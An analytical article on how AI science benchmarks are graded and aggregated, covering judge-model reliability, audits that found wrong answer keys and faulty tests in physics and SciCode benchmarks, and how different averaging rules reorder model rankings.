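Answering a research question may take several pages of argument, which no matching rule can check. The judge model for FrontierScience's research set goes through the ten-point rubric one criterion at a time and returns a total. In a sample problem on waves in a plasma, one criterion gives a point for keeping only the first two harmonics, and another gives 1.5 points for the correct condition for instability. The judge model must follow the rubric even where it judges the rubric to be wrong.

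Wang and colleagues apply the seven-point pass mark to each response and average the results over 30 runs. They mention the average number of points as an alternative. The two methods can rank models in opposite orders, as in this invented example with five problems:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Success rate | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 5.2 |
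| Model B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7 | 20% | 6.6 |

Model A leads by success rate and Model B by average points. A scientist who needs a finished solution would probably prefer A, and one who will complete the work herself might prefer B.

The pass mark also magnifies small grading errors. Wang and colleagues told the problem writers to keep human and model grades within half a point of each other overall. If the judge gave Model B half a point more on each problem, its average would rise only from 6.6 to 7.1, but its success rate would rise from 20% to 100%.

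The structure of a field's rubrics may matter for the same reason. Under the guidelines, criteria should be independent, but in the plasma example one criterion gives points for the general formula and another for its cold-plasma limit, which follows from it. A response could therefore lose several points for one early algebra mistake. The criteria in the sample chemistry problem are mostly separate explanations, such as why the chemists chose a certain catalyst. Physics responses might therefore fall below seven more often for reasons that have little to do with the model's understanding of physics, although two sample problems are too few to establish this.

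### How far to trust a judge model

The results of Chen and colleagues show that judge models read unusual formats better than fixed rules do. Judging whether two scientific answers are equivalent is harder, and the difficulty depends on the field. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges can tell if a response matches the answer key, using 500 responses in each of five areas. Most are cases on which models disagreed with each other or with human experts. Half of the responses match the key, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 was right on 74.6% of the physics cases, 88.0% in chemistry and 89.0% in biology. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 68.8% in physics and 84.0% in chemistry.

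Zheng and colleagues attribute the low physics scores to the algebra involved, such as factoring an expression or expanding it in a series. On answers rewritten into equivalent forms, GPT-5 scored below 50% in mathematics and physics. If most of those rewrites were valid, as intended, GPT-5 rejected more than half of them. These cases are deliberately difficult, and GPT-5 was correct about 90% of the time on two other tests of the same kind. On one of those tests, changing the wording of the judge's instructions lowered a mid-sized Qwen model's accuracy from 88.7% to 75.4%.

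Judge models, unlike rules, tend to be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A judge model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. But one specialized grader in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

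Judges do better with a detailed rubric. Zhao and colleagues had olympiad medalists grade the answers of five models to the 2025 international physics and chemistry olympiads, and then gave the same answers to Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both judges came within one point of the medalists' total for every model on both exams, which are worth 30 and 60 points. This is impressive agreement, with some limits:

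- The developers adjusted the judging procedure until it agreed with the medalists on these exams, so agreement on new exams could be lower.
- Errors on single questions partly cancel in a total. The two judges differed from each other by an average of 9.3% of the available points per question.
- One point can still decide a medal. By the medalists' grading, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 36.71 points in chemistry, and the gold threshold was 36.6.
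- Gemini models also took the top three places in the overall ranking, so a judge that favored its own family would be a concern. On the four 2026 exams, which Gemini 3.5 Flash graded alone, GPT-5.5 came first, which is some evidence against such a bias.

Zhao and colleagues found that chemistry questions about molecular structure were the hardest to grade, because a description in words may fit more than one molecule.

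The rubric seems to matter more than the strength of the judge. According to *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small, cheap judges gave the same scores as expensive ones when they had a rubric, and the choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores. The study found no sign that judges gave higher scores to models from their own family. Without the rubric, scores rose and began to differ between judges.

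A model that grades answers against a reference solution can be misled if that solution is wrong. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to mark physics work that people had already marked. When the researchers supplied a false solution, the models' marks moved further from the human ones, though the ranking of the responses stayed about the same.

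The results also depended heavily on the kind of work. On structured questions, the models ranked responses much as the human markers did, with a rank correlation above 0.6, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was above 0.83 on plots but close to zero on essays. Giving the models example essays with marks brought their average mark close to the human one, but the correlation stayed close to zero. Questions that ask for a hypothesis or a research plan probably resemble essays more than structured problems, so scores from model judges deserve less trust on them.

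### Two fields, two graders

Suites often grade different sciences in different ways, as these three do:

| Suite | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience, olympiad set | number or formula, compared by a judge model | number, formula or compound, compared by a judge model | short phrase, compared by a judge model |
| *ScienceArena* | rubric, scored by a judge model | rubric, scored by a judge model | official answer key, no judge model |
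| *SciEvalKit*, text benchmarks | derived formula or number | mostly option letters, some numbers | mostly option letters |

A gap between two fields in such a suite may come from the models, the questions or the graders. In FrontierScience, models did best in chemistry on both the olympiad and research sets. They did worst in biology on the olympiad set, where biology answers are phrases, and worst in physics on the research set, where all three sciences use rubrics. The grading may have contributed to this switch, but the questions also differ between the sets, so its effect can't be determined from the scores.

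*ScienceArena* has a similar problem. Its leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned 95.1% of the points in biology, 89.5% in physics and 86.3% in chemistry. Zhao and colleagues caution that biology's fixed answer key makes its grading less fragile, and that models can gain points on many of its questions by eliminating options. Models can also gain points by guessing. One biology question has five true-or-false statements and is worth five points, so guessing should earn about 2.5 if each statement is worth one. Six leading models averaged 2.83 on it. A model that guesses at a derivation in the physics exam earns almost nothing, so equal percentages in the two fields do not represent equal amounts of knowledge.

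## Wrong answer keys and correct answers marked wrong

A model can lose a point because its answer is wrong, because the grader failed to recognize a correct answer, or because the question or its answer key is faulty. A published score does not separate these cases, so someone who knows the subject has to work through the problem to tell them apart. In September 2026, a team of physicists, mostly at Yale University, published *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, which reports the results of doing this for six physics benchmarks. Colleagues from the trading firm Jump Trading took part, and the firm helped pay for the work.

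### How the physicists classified the failures

UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, three of the six benchmarks, draw on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote original questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects. CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions on condensed matter theory, and CritPt has 70 advanced challenges from across physics. The audit covered only text questions with a definite final answer.

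About 40 faculty members and younger researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields. They gave each case one label:

- *Benchmark error*: the answer key is wrong, or the question is ambiguous, contradictory or missing an assumption that a solver could not infer.
- *Grader error*: the question and key are sound and the model's answer is correct, but the grader rejected it.
- *Model error*: the question and key are sound and the model's answer is wrong.

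If a question was faulty, the case counted as a benchmark error even when the model had also made a mistake, so the number of benchmark errors does not equal the number of times the model was right.

For four of the benchmarks, the team chose which questions to review by running one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, the model got up to five attempts at each question, and reviewers saw only the questions it failed every time. On PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, it got one attempt at each of 100 randomly drawn questions per benchmark, and reviewers again saw only the failures. Across these four runs, it failed 250 of 502 questions. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the team had no original verdicts on individual questions, so reviewers checked all 50 CMT questions and the 56 CritPt challenges for which the team could find a suitable expert.

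| Benchmark | Total | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 26 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| All six | 308 | 194 | 95 | 19 |

The total combines two kinds of count. The first four rows include only answers that a grader rejected. In the last two, the benchmark errors are faulty questions among all those reviewed, regardless of the model's answer. Among the 250 rejected answers, 57% are benchmark errors, 38% are grader errors and 5% are model errors, so the result does not depend on combining the two counts.

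PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based graders, account for 88 of the 95 grader errors. In HLE-Physics, where a judge model compares answers, nearly all the errors are in the questions and answer keys.

### What the errors look like

In one PHYBench question, three identical balls sit on a smooth surface, touching each other, with a rope around them at the height of their centers. A fourth ball sits on top. Each ball weighs P, and the solver must find the tension in the rope. The top ball pushes each lower ball outward with a horizontal force of P/(3√2). The rope pulls each ball inward with a force of √3 times the tension. Setting the two forces equal gives a tension of P/(3√6), which was GPT-5.6 Sol's answer.

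PHYBench's grader gave a model zero for the answer P/(3√6), although it equals the answer key's (√6/18)P. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key's form, and both are about 0.136P. The grader scores an answer by how many edits it takes to turn one formula into the other.

Challenge 44 in CritPt is underspecified. It concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, which describes magnetic spins on a hexagonal lattice. The question sets the three coupling strengths to 1 and asks, among other things, for the lowest energy to three decimal places, but it does not give the Hamiltonian, the expression that defines the energy. Physicists write this Hamiltonian with either Pauli matrices σ or spin operators S, where S = σ/2. Every term multiplies two of these operators, so using S makes the energies a quarter as large. Two careful solvers could therefore get different answers,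 and the key can match only one. The reviewer repaired the question by writing out the Hamiltonian with Pauli matrices.

Other keys are wrong. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, but the key is −√2. The question's author had the right formula but made an arithmetic error in the last line. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer of 2 − √2 is correct. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron was in flight without giving a distance or a speed.

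### How correction changed scores and ranks

The team removed the faulty questions it had found in the first four benchmarks. In CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, it repaired faulty questions where it could and dropped three. It then reran the models, using a judge model to grade all six benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after these changes.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
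|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.6 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

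On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol moves from last of the three models to first. It had trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 20 points and now leads it by one answer out of 348, which is effectively a tie. Most of the original gap probably came from how the models wrote their formulas. UGPhysics also gets a new leader, by a slightly larger margin.

The order on HLE-Physics stays the same, but GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grows from 6 points to 14. A wrong key marks every model's correct answer wrong, so it tends to narrow the gaps between scores without changing the order. A strict matching rule can distort a ranking more, because it most penalizes models whose notation differs from the key's. Part of the 14-point lead is due to tools, which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could use on the three expert-written benchmarks and Gemini 3.1 Pro could not.

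In one of the remaining failures on HLE-Physics, all four of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts found the correct symmetry factors of three diagrams, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors. In another, all four applied a center-of-mass argument to the landing points of a projectile's fragments, although the fragments may land at different times. These are mistakes of attention and scope more than gaps in knowledge. High corrected scores also don't show that a model can do physics research. The team has used AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics without fully solving any of them.

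### How far to trust the corrected scores

On the four benchmarks where reviewers saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, the corrections could only raise that model's score. Nobody checked the 252 answers that the graders accepted, some of which may have matched a wrong key or come from an ambiguous question.

In HLE-Physics, the 116 retained questions are the 104 that GPT-5.6 Sol had already answered correctly in the selection run, plus 12 others, so a high score on them is almost guaranteed. The model had 382 of 808 answers accepted before the audit and 365 of 464 after it. The number of accepted answers fell, and the score rose because the 86 questions judged faulty were removed from the denominator. If the reviewers were right about those questions, removing them is reasonable, but the resulting score of 78.7% is probably somewhat too high.

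The selection also biases the comparison between models in favor of GPT-5.6 Sol. A faulty question stays in the set if GPT-5.6 Sol happened to match its key and is removed if the model didn't. Another model may have matched the keys of removed questions and missed those that were kept. FrontierScience has the opposite bias, because questions that OpenAI's own models could solve were removed.

CMT-Benchmark offers cleaner evidence because reviewers checked every question, kept 49 of the 50 and used the same grader before and after the corrections. GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The repairs are the weak point because they need judgment. In one question about the quantum Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, GPT-5.6 Sol's first answer matched neither the original key nor the corrected one. The reviewer then specified which kind of correlation one statement referred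 to, and the model answered correctly. Some physicists might say that a good solver should have considered both readings.

CritPt's score rises from 32.3% to 87.5%, the largest jump outside the two benchmarks with rule-based graders, but its two scores are the hardest to compare. The 32.3% is from Artificial Analysis and covers all 70 challenges, while the 87.5% covers only the 54 retained ones. CritPt's developers keep the official answers private, so the auditors worked out their own, with one reviewer per challenge and AI tools allowed.

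GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the original versions of the 56 audited challenges when the auditors graded it against their own answers. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall, twice the published figure. So most of the difference comes from how the two groups ran and graded the test, though it isn't clear which part of that process is responsible. Anthropic separately obtained corrections to 31 of the challenges, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% with those corrections, which broadly supports the auditors' findings.

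Two people independently labeled 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed on 56, which went to a third reviewer. Most of these disagreements were over whether the question or the grader was at fault. Only 22 were over whether the model was at fault. Even if all 22 were counted against the model, it would be at fault in at most 34 of the 250 cases, or 14%. The reviewers could also see an AI-generated preliminary review, which may have influenced both of them in the same direction.

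### Humanity's Last Exam in other sciences

Doubts about HLE began in July 2025, when FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI research agents, announced that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. It combined human review with AI analysis and compared the answers with published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

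The way HLE was built makes a high error rate unsurprising. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that contributors could submit only questions that leading models failed, and that reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. When a question's key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, so nearly every such question gets past the model test. The organizers logged over 70,000 attempts and sent about 13,000 questions that the models failed to human review. If 3% of the 70,000 had wrong keys, and nearly all of those got through, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000.

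Phan and colleagues replied to the criticism in a later version of their paper. They had experts re-solve a sample of 200 questions, let the contributors who wrote them respond, and estimated that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public questions. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%, or 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Phan and colleagues say this one-reviewer rule is close to the one FutureHouse used. They also argue that some answers rest on the contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't look up, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. They promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling.

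Their point about single reviewers is a good one, since in several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled a question the others had doubted. But authors are not neutral judges of their own questions, and an answer that only its author can confirm is a poor basis for a score. Even by the organizers' own figure, about one in six biology, chemistry and health questions is in dispute.

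Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the remaining failures. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal version of the Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) paper, reports a score of 25.3% for GPT-5. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong and no model matches them, they explain about a fifth of GPT-5's failures. They would explain nearly two-fifths of the failures of a model that scores 60%.

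In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues from Alibaba and its Qwen model group checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final internal review. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many repairs changed only the worked explanation, which has no effect on a model's score, so these numbers look worse than they are.

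The team's results suggest that the repairs changed the wording or the key of about 26% of the text-only questions. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on those questions and 7.8 points on the whole set. Since the other questions stayed the same, the ratio of the two gains gives the share that changed. The scores of four other models give the same share, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%.

The seven models in the results table gained between 8 and 12 points on the whole set, and their order did not change. Gemini 3 Pro led with 48.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most. Because models helped to check and repair the answers, the new keys may be biased toward answers that models tend to give. The keys show no sign of favoring Alibaba's own model, whose gain was among the smaller ones.

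HLE-Verified is the only one of these audits to apply one procedure to several sciences, and it found different problems in each. Among the questions that did not pass the first check, reviewers judged 38% of the biology and medicine keys wrong. One of those keys attributed a complete paralysis of the third cranial nerve to damage in the reticular formation, but the nerve's nuclei are in the midbrain. In physics, reviewers could confirm fewer than 30% of the keys and left most of the rest undecided. The Yale-led team later used specialists in each subfield and found at least 86 of the 202 text questions faulty.

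Zhai and colleagues compared scores before and after repair and found the largest gains in physics and in biology and medicine, with smaller gains in chemistry and computer science.

### Faulty tests in SciCode

SciCode, the benchmark of research programming, has similar flaws in its unit tests. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined all 65 test problems and found 263 defects. Of these, 192 could cause a correct program to fail, and only eight made a test too lenient. Those 192 defects affect 58 of the 64 problems that the team could repair. The one problem they could not repair has no unique answer, so a correct program may fail it, and every published SciCode score includes it.

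Most of the 192 take specialist knowledge to spot. In the most common kind, the question leaves a convention open but the answer key accepts only one. One task is to factor a matrix into two others. The answer is valid whether or not the solver flips the sign of the last column, but the test accepted only one version. A test for a random simulation of the helium atom depended on a particular sequence of random numbers. Another test required agreement to 15 digits, about the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic.

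One cause was a plotting package missing from an older version of the grading software, which made every step of one problem fail whatever the program did.

SciCode counts a problem as solved only if every step passes, which magnifies the effect of these faults. Problems have about 4.5 scored steps on average. If a model got every step right but faulty tests rejected a random fifth of them, it would pass only about 37% of the problems.

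Hu and colleagues ran 12 models on the original and corrected versions. Scores on whole problems rose from 9–27% to 69–92%. Seed 2.1 Pro, a ByteDance model, led on the original version with 17 of the 64 problems and came sixth on the corrected one with 51. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 15 problems to 59 and took first place. Most of these results come from a single run, so a two-problem lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another. The change in the gaps between models is more interesting than the change in rank. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview by two problems on the original version and by eight on the corrected one.

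The corrections changed both the tests and the wording of the questions. To separate the two effects, the team graded the original programs again with the corrected tests. GPT-5.5 had originally passed 160 of 287 steps. The corrected tests alone raised this to 200, and new attempts at the corrected questions raised it to 273. So about a third of the gain came from the corrected tests, and the rest came from clearer questions and chance variation between attempts.

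Clarifying the questions may also have made them easier. The team says it added only what a solver needs to reach a unique answer, and its examples support this. But the same people wrote and reviewed the corrections, and no outside group has checked them blind.

These faults also affect earlier results. *SciEvalKit* reported its SciCode scores before the correction existed, so the 11 problems credited to Gemini 3 Pro are a poor measure of how many it could solve. The faults also affect research that uses SciCode for other purposes. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which tests whether AI can find mistakes in scientific code, uses SciCode's tests to decide which programs are defective, and notes that some of those programs may be correct.

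### How faulty items imitate a weak field

Suppose a model solves a share *a* of the sound items in a field, and a share *f* of the field's items are faulty in a way that rejects correct answers. If the model never matches a faulty key by luck, its reported score is

score = *a* × (1 − *f*).

For HLE-Physics, the error rate *f* is at least 86/202, or 43%, so a model that solves 90% of the sound questions would score about 52%. In biology, chemistry and health, where the organizers' error rate is 18%, the same model would score about 74%. It would look 22 points weaker in physics despite solving the same share of sound questions. The two error rates come from different reviewers with different standards, so the real gap may be smaller, but HLE-Verified used a single procedure and its uneven gains point to the same problem.

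The formula also predicts GPT-5.6 Sol's corrected score reasonably well. Dividing its original 47.3% by 57%, the share of questions that are sound, gives 82%, slightly above the measured 78.7%. The estimate is probably too high because the model sometimes matched the answer key on faulty questions.

Faulty items also shrink the differences between models. If one model solves 90% of the sound items and another 80%, the gap in reported scores is 5.7 points when 43% of items are faulty and 8.2 points when 18% are. A field with many errors also looks hard for every model, and models can seem to have stopped improving in it when they are close to the highest score the keys allow.

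Filtering out questions that models answer correctly makes error rates more unequal between fields. Suppose two fields each start with 1,000 draft questions, 30 of which have wrong keys. In the first field, the filter models solve 90% of the sound questions, so 97 sound questions survive along with the 30 with wrong keys, which make up 24% of the final set. In the second field, the filter models solve only 60%, so 388 sound questions survive and the share with wrong keys is 7%. A later model that solves 80% of the surviving sound questions in both fields would score 61% in the first and 74% in the second. It would appear weaker in the field where the earlier models did better, although the question writers in both fields made mistakes equally often.

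## How field scores are averaged into one ranking

The developers of a suite have a score for each model on each benchmark, and they need to combine these into one number per model. They can use several averaging rules, which weight the sciences differently and can put different models first from the same scores.

### Five averaging rules

Suppose a suite has *B* benchmarks, sorted into *F* fields or *G* groups. Benchmark *b* has N(b) of the suite's *N* items, and a model scores S(b) on it.

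| Rule | Formula | Weight of benchmark *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Average over items | sum of N(b) × S(b), divided by *N* | N(b) / *N* |
| Average over fields | mean score within each field, then the mean of the *F* field scores | 1 / (*F* × number of benchmarks in its field) |
| Average over groups | mean score within each group, then the mean of the *G* group scores | 1 / (*G* × number of benchmarks in its group) |
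| Mean rank | mean of the model's places on the *B* benchmarks | 1 / *B*, counted in places |
| Mean win rate | mean share of the other models that it beats, with a tie as half a win | 1 / *B*, counted in wins |

A field's *effective weight* is the combined weight of its benchmarks in the aggregate score. If physics has an effective weight of 25%, a model that gains four points in physics gains one point overall.

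An average over items gives the most weight to the longest benchmark. *SciEvalKit* has two text benchmarks in life science: ProteinLMBench, with 944 questions, and TRQA, a biomedical benchmark whose scores are consistent with a set of 172 questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.19 on ProteinLMBench and 59.88 on TRQA. The plain mean of the two is 40.5, but the average over items is 27.2 because ProteinLMBench carries 85% of the weight. GPT-4o gets 55.3 by the plain mean and 58.2 over items, which puts it 15 and 31 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Much of that lead may come from the suspected grading fault in the protein scores.

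Mean rank and mean win rate ignore the size of the gaps between models. This is useful when benchmarks have very different scales, as when the best model gets 17% on one and 94% on another. If every model takes every benchmark, the two measures always give the same order, because with *M* models

mean win rate = (*M* − mean rank) / (*M* − 1).

They can disagree when some scores are missing. Both depend on which other models are on the list, so adding or removing a weak model can change which model comes first.

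### How SciEvalKit combines its text scores

The developers of *SciEvalKit* sorted its 11 text benchmarks into four groups according to the ability they test. Six benchmarks test knowledge, two test code, two test symbolic reasoning and one, ResearchBench, tests the generation of hypotheses. They average the scores within each group and then average the four group scores. These are the top six of the 18 models:

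| Model | Knowledge | Code | Symbolic reasoning | Hypotheses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.06 | 29.57 | 45.19 | 61.51 | 50.58 |
| Qwen3-Max | 63.14 | 43.97 | 41.04 | 42.12 | 47.57 |
| GPT-5 | 74.05 | 29.21 | 39.91 | 45.67 | 47.21 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 60.67 | 21.73 | 40.36 | 56.10 | 44.72 |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.98 | 18.00 | 49.93 | 40.62 | 43.63 |
| o3 | 76.05 | 25.26 | 38.14 | 34.14 | 43.40 |

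Gemini 3 Pro ranks first in two of the five columns in the developers' table, one of which is the overall score, although the developers write that it ranks first in four of five dimensions. OpenAI's o3 leads in knowledge, where Gemini 3 Pro is fourth. Qwen3-Max leads in code, and Qwen3-VL leads in symbolic reasoning.

Each group counts for 25%, so each knowledge benchmark counts for a sixth of its group's share, about 4.2%, while ResearchBench counts for the full 25%. Adding up the benchmark weights by field gives these effective weights. A field's score here is the mean of its benchmark scores.

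| Field | Benchmarks | Effective weight | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | CMPhysBench, PHYSICS | 25% | Qwen3-VL (49.93) |
| Astronomy | AstroVisBench | 12.5% | Qwen3-Max (75.64) |
| Earth science | ClimaQA, EarthSE | 8.3% | o3 (81.59) |
| Life science | ProteinLMBench, TRQA | 8.3% | o3 (64.74) |
| Chemistry | ChemBench | 4.2% | Gemini 3 Pro (73.08) |
| Materials science | MaScQA | 4.2% | o3 (93.85) |
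| Several fields | ResearchBench | 25% | Gemini 3 Pro (61.51) |
| Several fields | SciCode | 12.5% | Gemini 3 Pro (16.92) |

Physics counts six times as much as chemistry. The developers describe averaging within groups as "domain-balanced", but no step in the calculation balances the fields. Chemistry gets a low weight because its only text benchmark is in the largest group, and astronomy gets three times chemistry's weight because its benchmark is a programming test.

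Grouping is reasonable because knowledge questions are the easiest kind to produce, and if all 11 benchmarks counted equally, the six knowledge benchmarks would make up 55% of the total. Grouping keeps them from outweighing harder tests, but it also gives a very large weight to any benchmark that is alone in its group.

It is unclear how much science ResearchBench contains. *SciEvalKit* lists it as multidisciplinary in one table, but its appendix describes 1,000 paper-writing tasks and 200 review-writing tasks, all drawn from recent machine-learning conferences. If the appendix is right, a quarter of the science score comes from computer science tasks.

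Weights vary even more per item than per field. SciCode has 65 problems and 12.5% of the weight, so each problem moves the overall score by 0.19 points. Each ProteinLMBench question moves it by 0.0044 points, so one SciCode problem counts as much as about 44 protein questions. This is a concern because Hu and colleagues found defects in most SciCode problems that could cause a correct program to be marked wrong.

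o3 leads in the most fields but is sixth overall. Two of its three leads are tiny. In earth science it is 0.14 points ahead of GPT-5.1, and in materials science it is two questions ahead of GPT-5, assuming MaScQA has 650 questions, as its scores suggest. But o3 is first or close to first in three of the six sciences, and its sixth place comes mostly from ResearchBench, where it scored 34.14 and beat only two models.

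### Five rules, four leaders

Applying other rules to the same scores gives the following rankings. The average over fields leaves out ResearchBench and SciCode, which don't belong to a single field. In the last row, a lower number is better.

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups, as published | Gemini 3 Pro (50.58) | Qwen3-Max (47.57) | GPT-5 (47.21) |
| Four groups without ResearchBench, leaving three | Qwen3-Max (49.38) | GPT-5 (47.72) | Gemini 3 Pro (46.94) |
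| All 11 benchmarks equal | GPT-5 (57.11) | o3 (56.11) | Gemini 3 Pro (55.22) |
| Six fields equal | o3 (65.16) | GPT-5 (64.77) | Qwen3-Max (62.21) |
| Mean rank on 11 benchmarks | GPT-5 (4.14) | Gemini 3 Pro (4.27) | o3 (5.27) |

Four models can claim first place. Only GPT-5 is in the top three under every rule, and the published ranking puts it third.

Gemini 3 Pro's published lead over GPT-5 is 3.37 points. ResearchBench adds 3.96 points to that lead, symbolic reasoning adds 1.32 and code adds 0.09, while knowledge reduces it by 2.00. Without ResearchBench, GPT-5 would be ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. If the other three groups share the remaining weight equally, Gemini 3 Pro stays first as long as ResearchBench, which has a published weight of 25%, counts for more than about 11%. Below that, Qwen3-Max ranks first. Accepting the published leader therefore means accepting that a single benchmark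 of hypothesis generation, or possibly of machine-learning papers, deserves more than about a ninth of a science score.

GPT-5's first place under equal weights is no more secure. It depends on ProteinLMBench, where Gemini 3 Pro's score of 21.19 may be the result of a grading fault. If Gemini 3 Pro had scored just over 42 there, still well below GPT-5's 59.22, it would have led on the equal-weight average as well.

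Averaging ranks gives the oddest result. Gemini 3 Pro beats GPT-5 on seven of the 11 benchmarks, but GPT-5 has the better mean rank because Gemini 3 Pro came twelfth on EarthSE and eleventh on ProteinLMBench. Removing Kimi K2, which came eleventh in the published order, reverses their order, although neither model's scores change. Kimi K2 loses to GPT-5 on every benchmark, so removing it leaves GPT-5's ranks unchanged. But it beats Gemini 3 Pro on EarthSE and ProteinLMBench, so without it Gemini 3 Pro moves up one place on each, and its mean rank improves to 4.09.

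The newest listed version of *SciEvalKit* is dated 6 January 2026, and these models all date from 2025 or earlier, so none of the five rankings is a guide to which model to use now.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

An effective weight describes how a model's own points add up to its total. A benchmark's effect on the ranking depends on that weight multiplied by the gap between models' scores on it. If every model scores 35 on a benchmark, it adds the same amount to every total and doesn't affect the order, whatever its weight.

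PHYSICS and AstroVisBench each make up 12.5% of *SciEvalKit*'s text score. The 18 models score between 25.45 and 37.96 on PHYSICS, so it can add at most 1.6 points to the gap between two models' text scores. On AstroVisBench, scores range from 29.84 to 75.64 even after excluding two models with scores near zero, so it can add up to 5.7 points among the remaining models.

Nearly all of the range in AstroVisBench scores comes from Qwen3-Max, which scored 75.64, 27 points above the next-best model, Ling-flash-2.0, at 48.12. Most other models scored between 30 and 45. Qwen3-Max is second overall by only 0.36 points, and AstroVisBench alone gives it 3.9 points over GPT-5. With a score of 48.12 in astronomy, it would have been fourth overall. Its score could reflect real skill at astronomy code, but it came third on SciCode, the other programming benchmark, where it solved eight problems and Gemini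 3 Pro solved 11. A result this far from the others should be rerun before it determines a model's place in a ranking.

Averaging raw scores gives more influence to benchmarks where scores vary widely, whether the variation comes from differences in ability, a grader that fails for some models, or a single strange result. Averaging ranks instead removes the effect of spread, but it treats a two-question lead in materials science as equal to a 27-point lead in astronomy. Dividing each benchmark's scores by their standard deviation before averaging is a compromise, but it gives a benchmark where models differ only by luck as much influence as one that measures differences in ability.

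### Humanity's Last Exam and the Artificial Analysis index

Two totals that are much more widely quoted than *SciEvalKit*'s give the sciences small and uneven weights. Humanity's Last Exam averages over items, so each subject's weight is its share of the questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives the shares:

| Subject | Effective weight |
|---|---|
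| Mathematics | 41% |
| Biology and medicine | 11% |
| Computer science and AI | 10% |
| Physics | 9% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% |
| Other | 9% |
| Chemistry | 7% |
| Engineering | 4% |

Physics, chemistry, and biology with medicine together make up 27%, and earth science, astronomy and materials science have no category of their own. A 20-point improvement in chemistry raises a model's exam score by 1.4 points, while the same improvement in mathematics raises it by 8.2. The organizers wanted this emphasis because they regard hard mathematics as a test of reasoning that carries over to other subjects. But it makes the total mainly a mathematics score, so a chemist could easily mistake a model that is better at mathematics for one that is better at chemistry.

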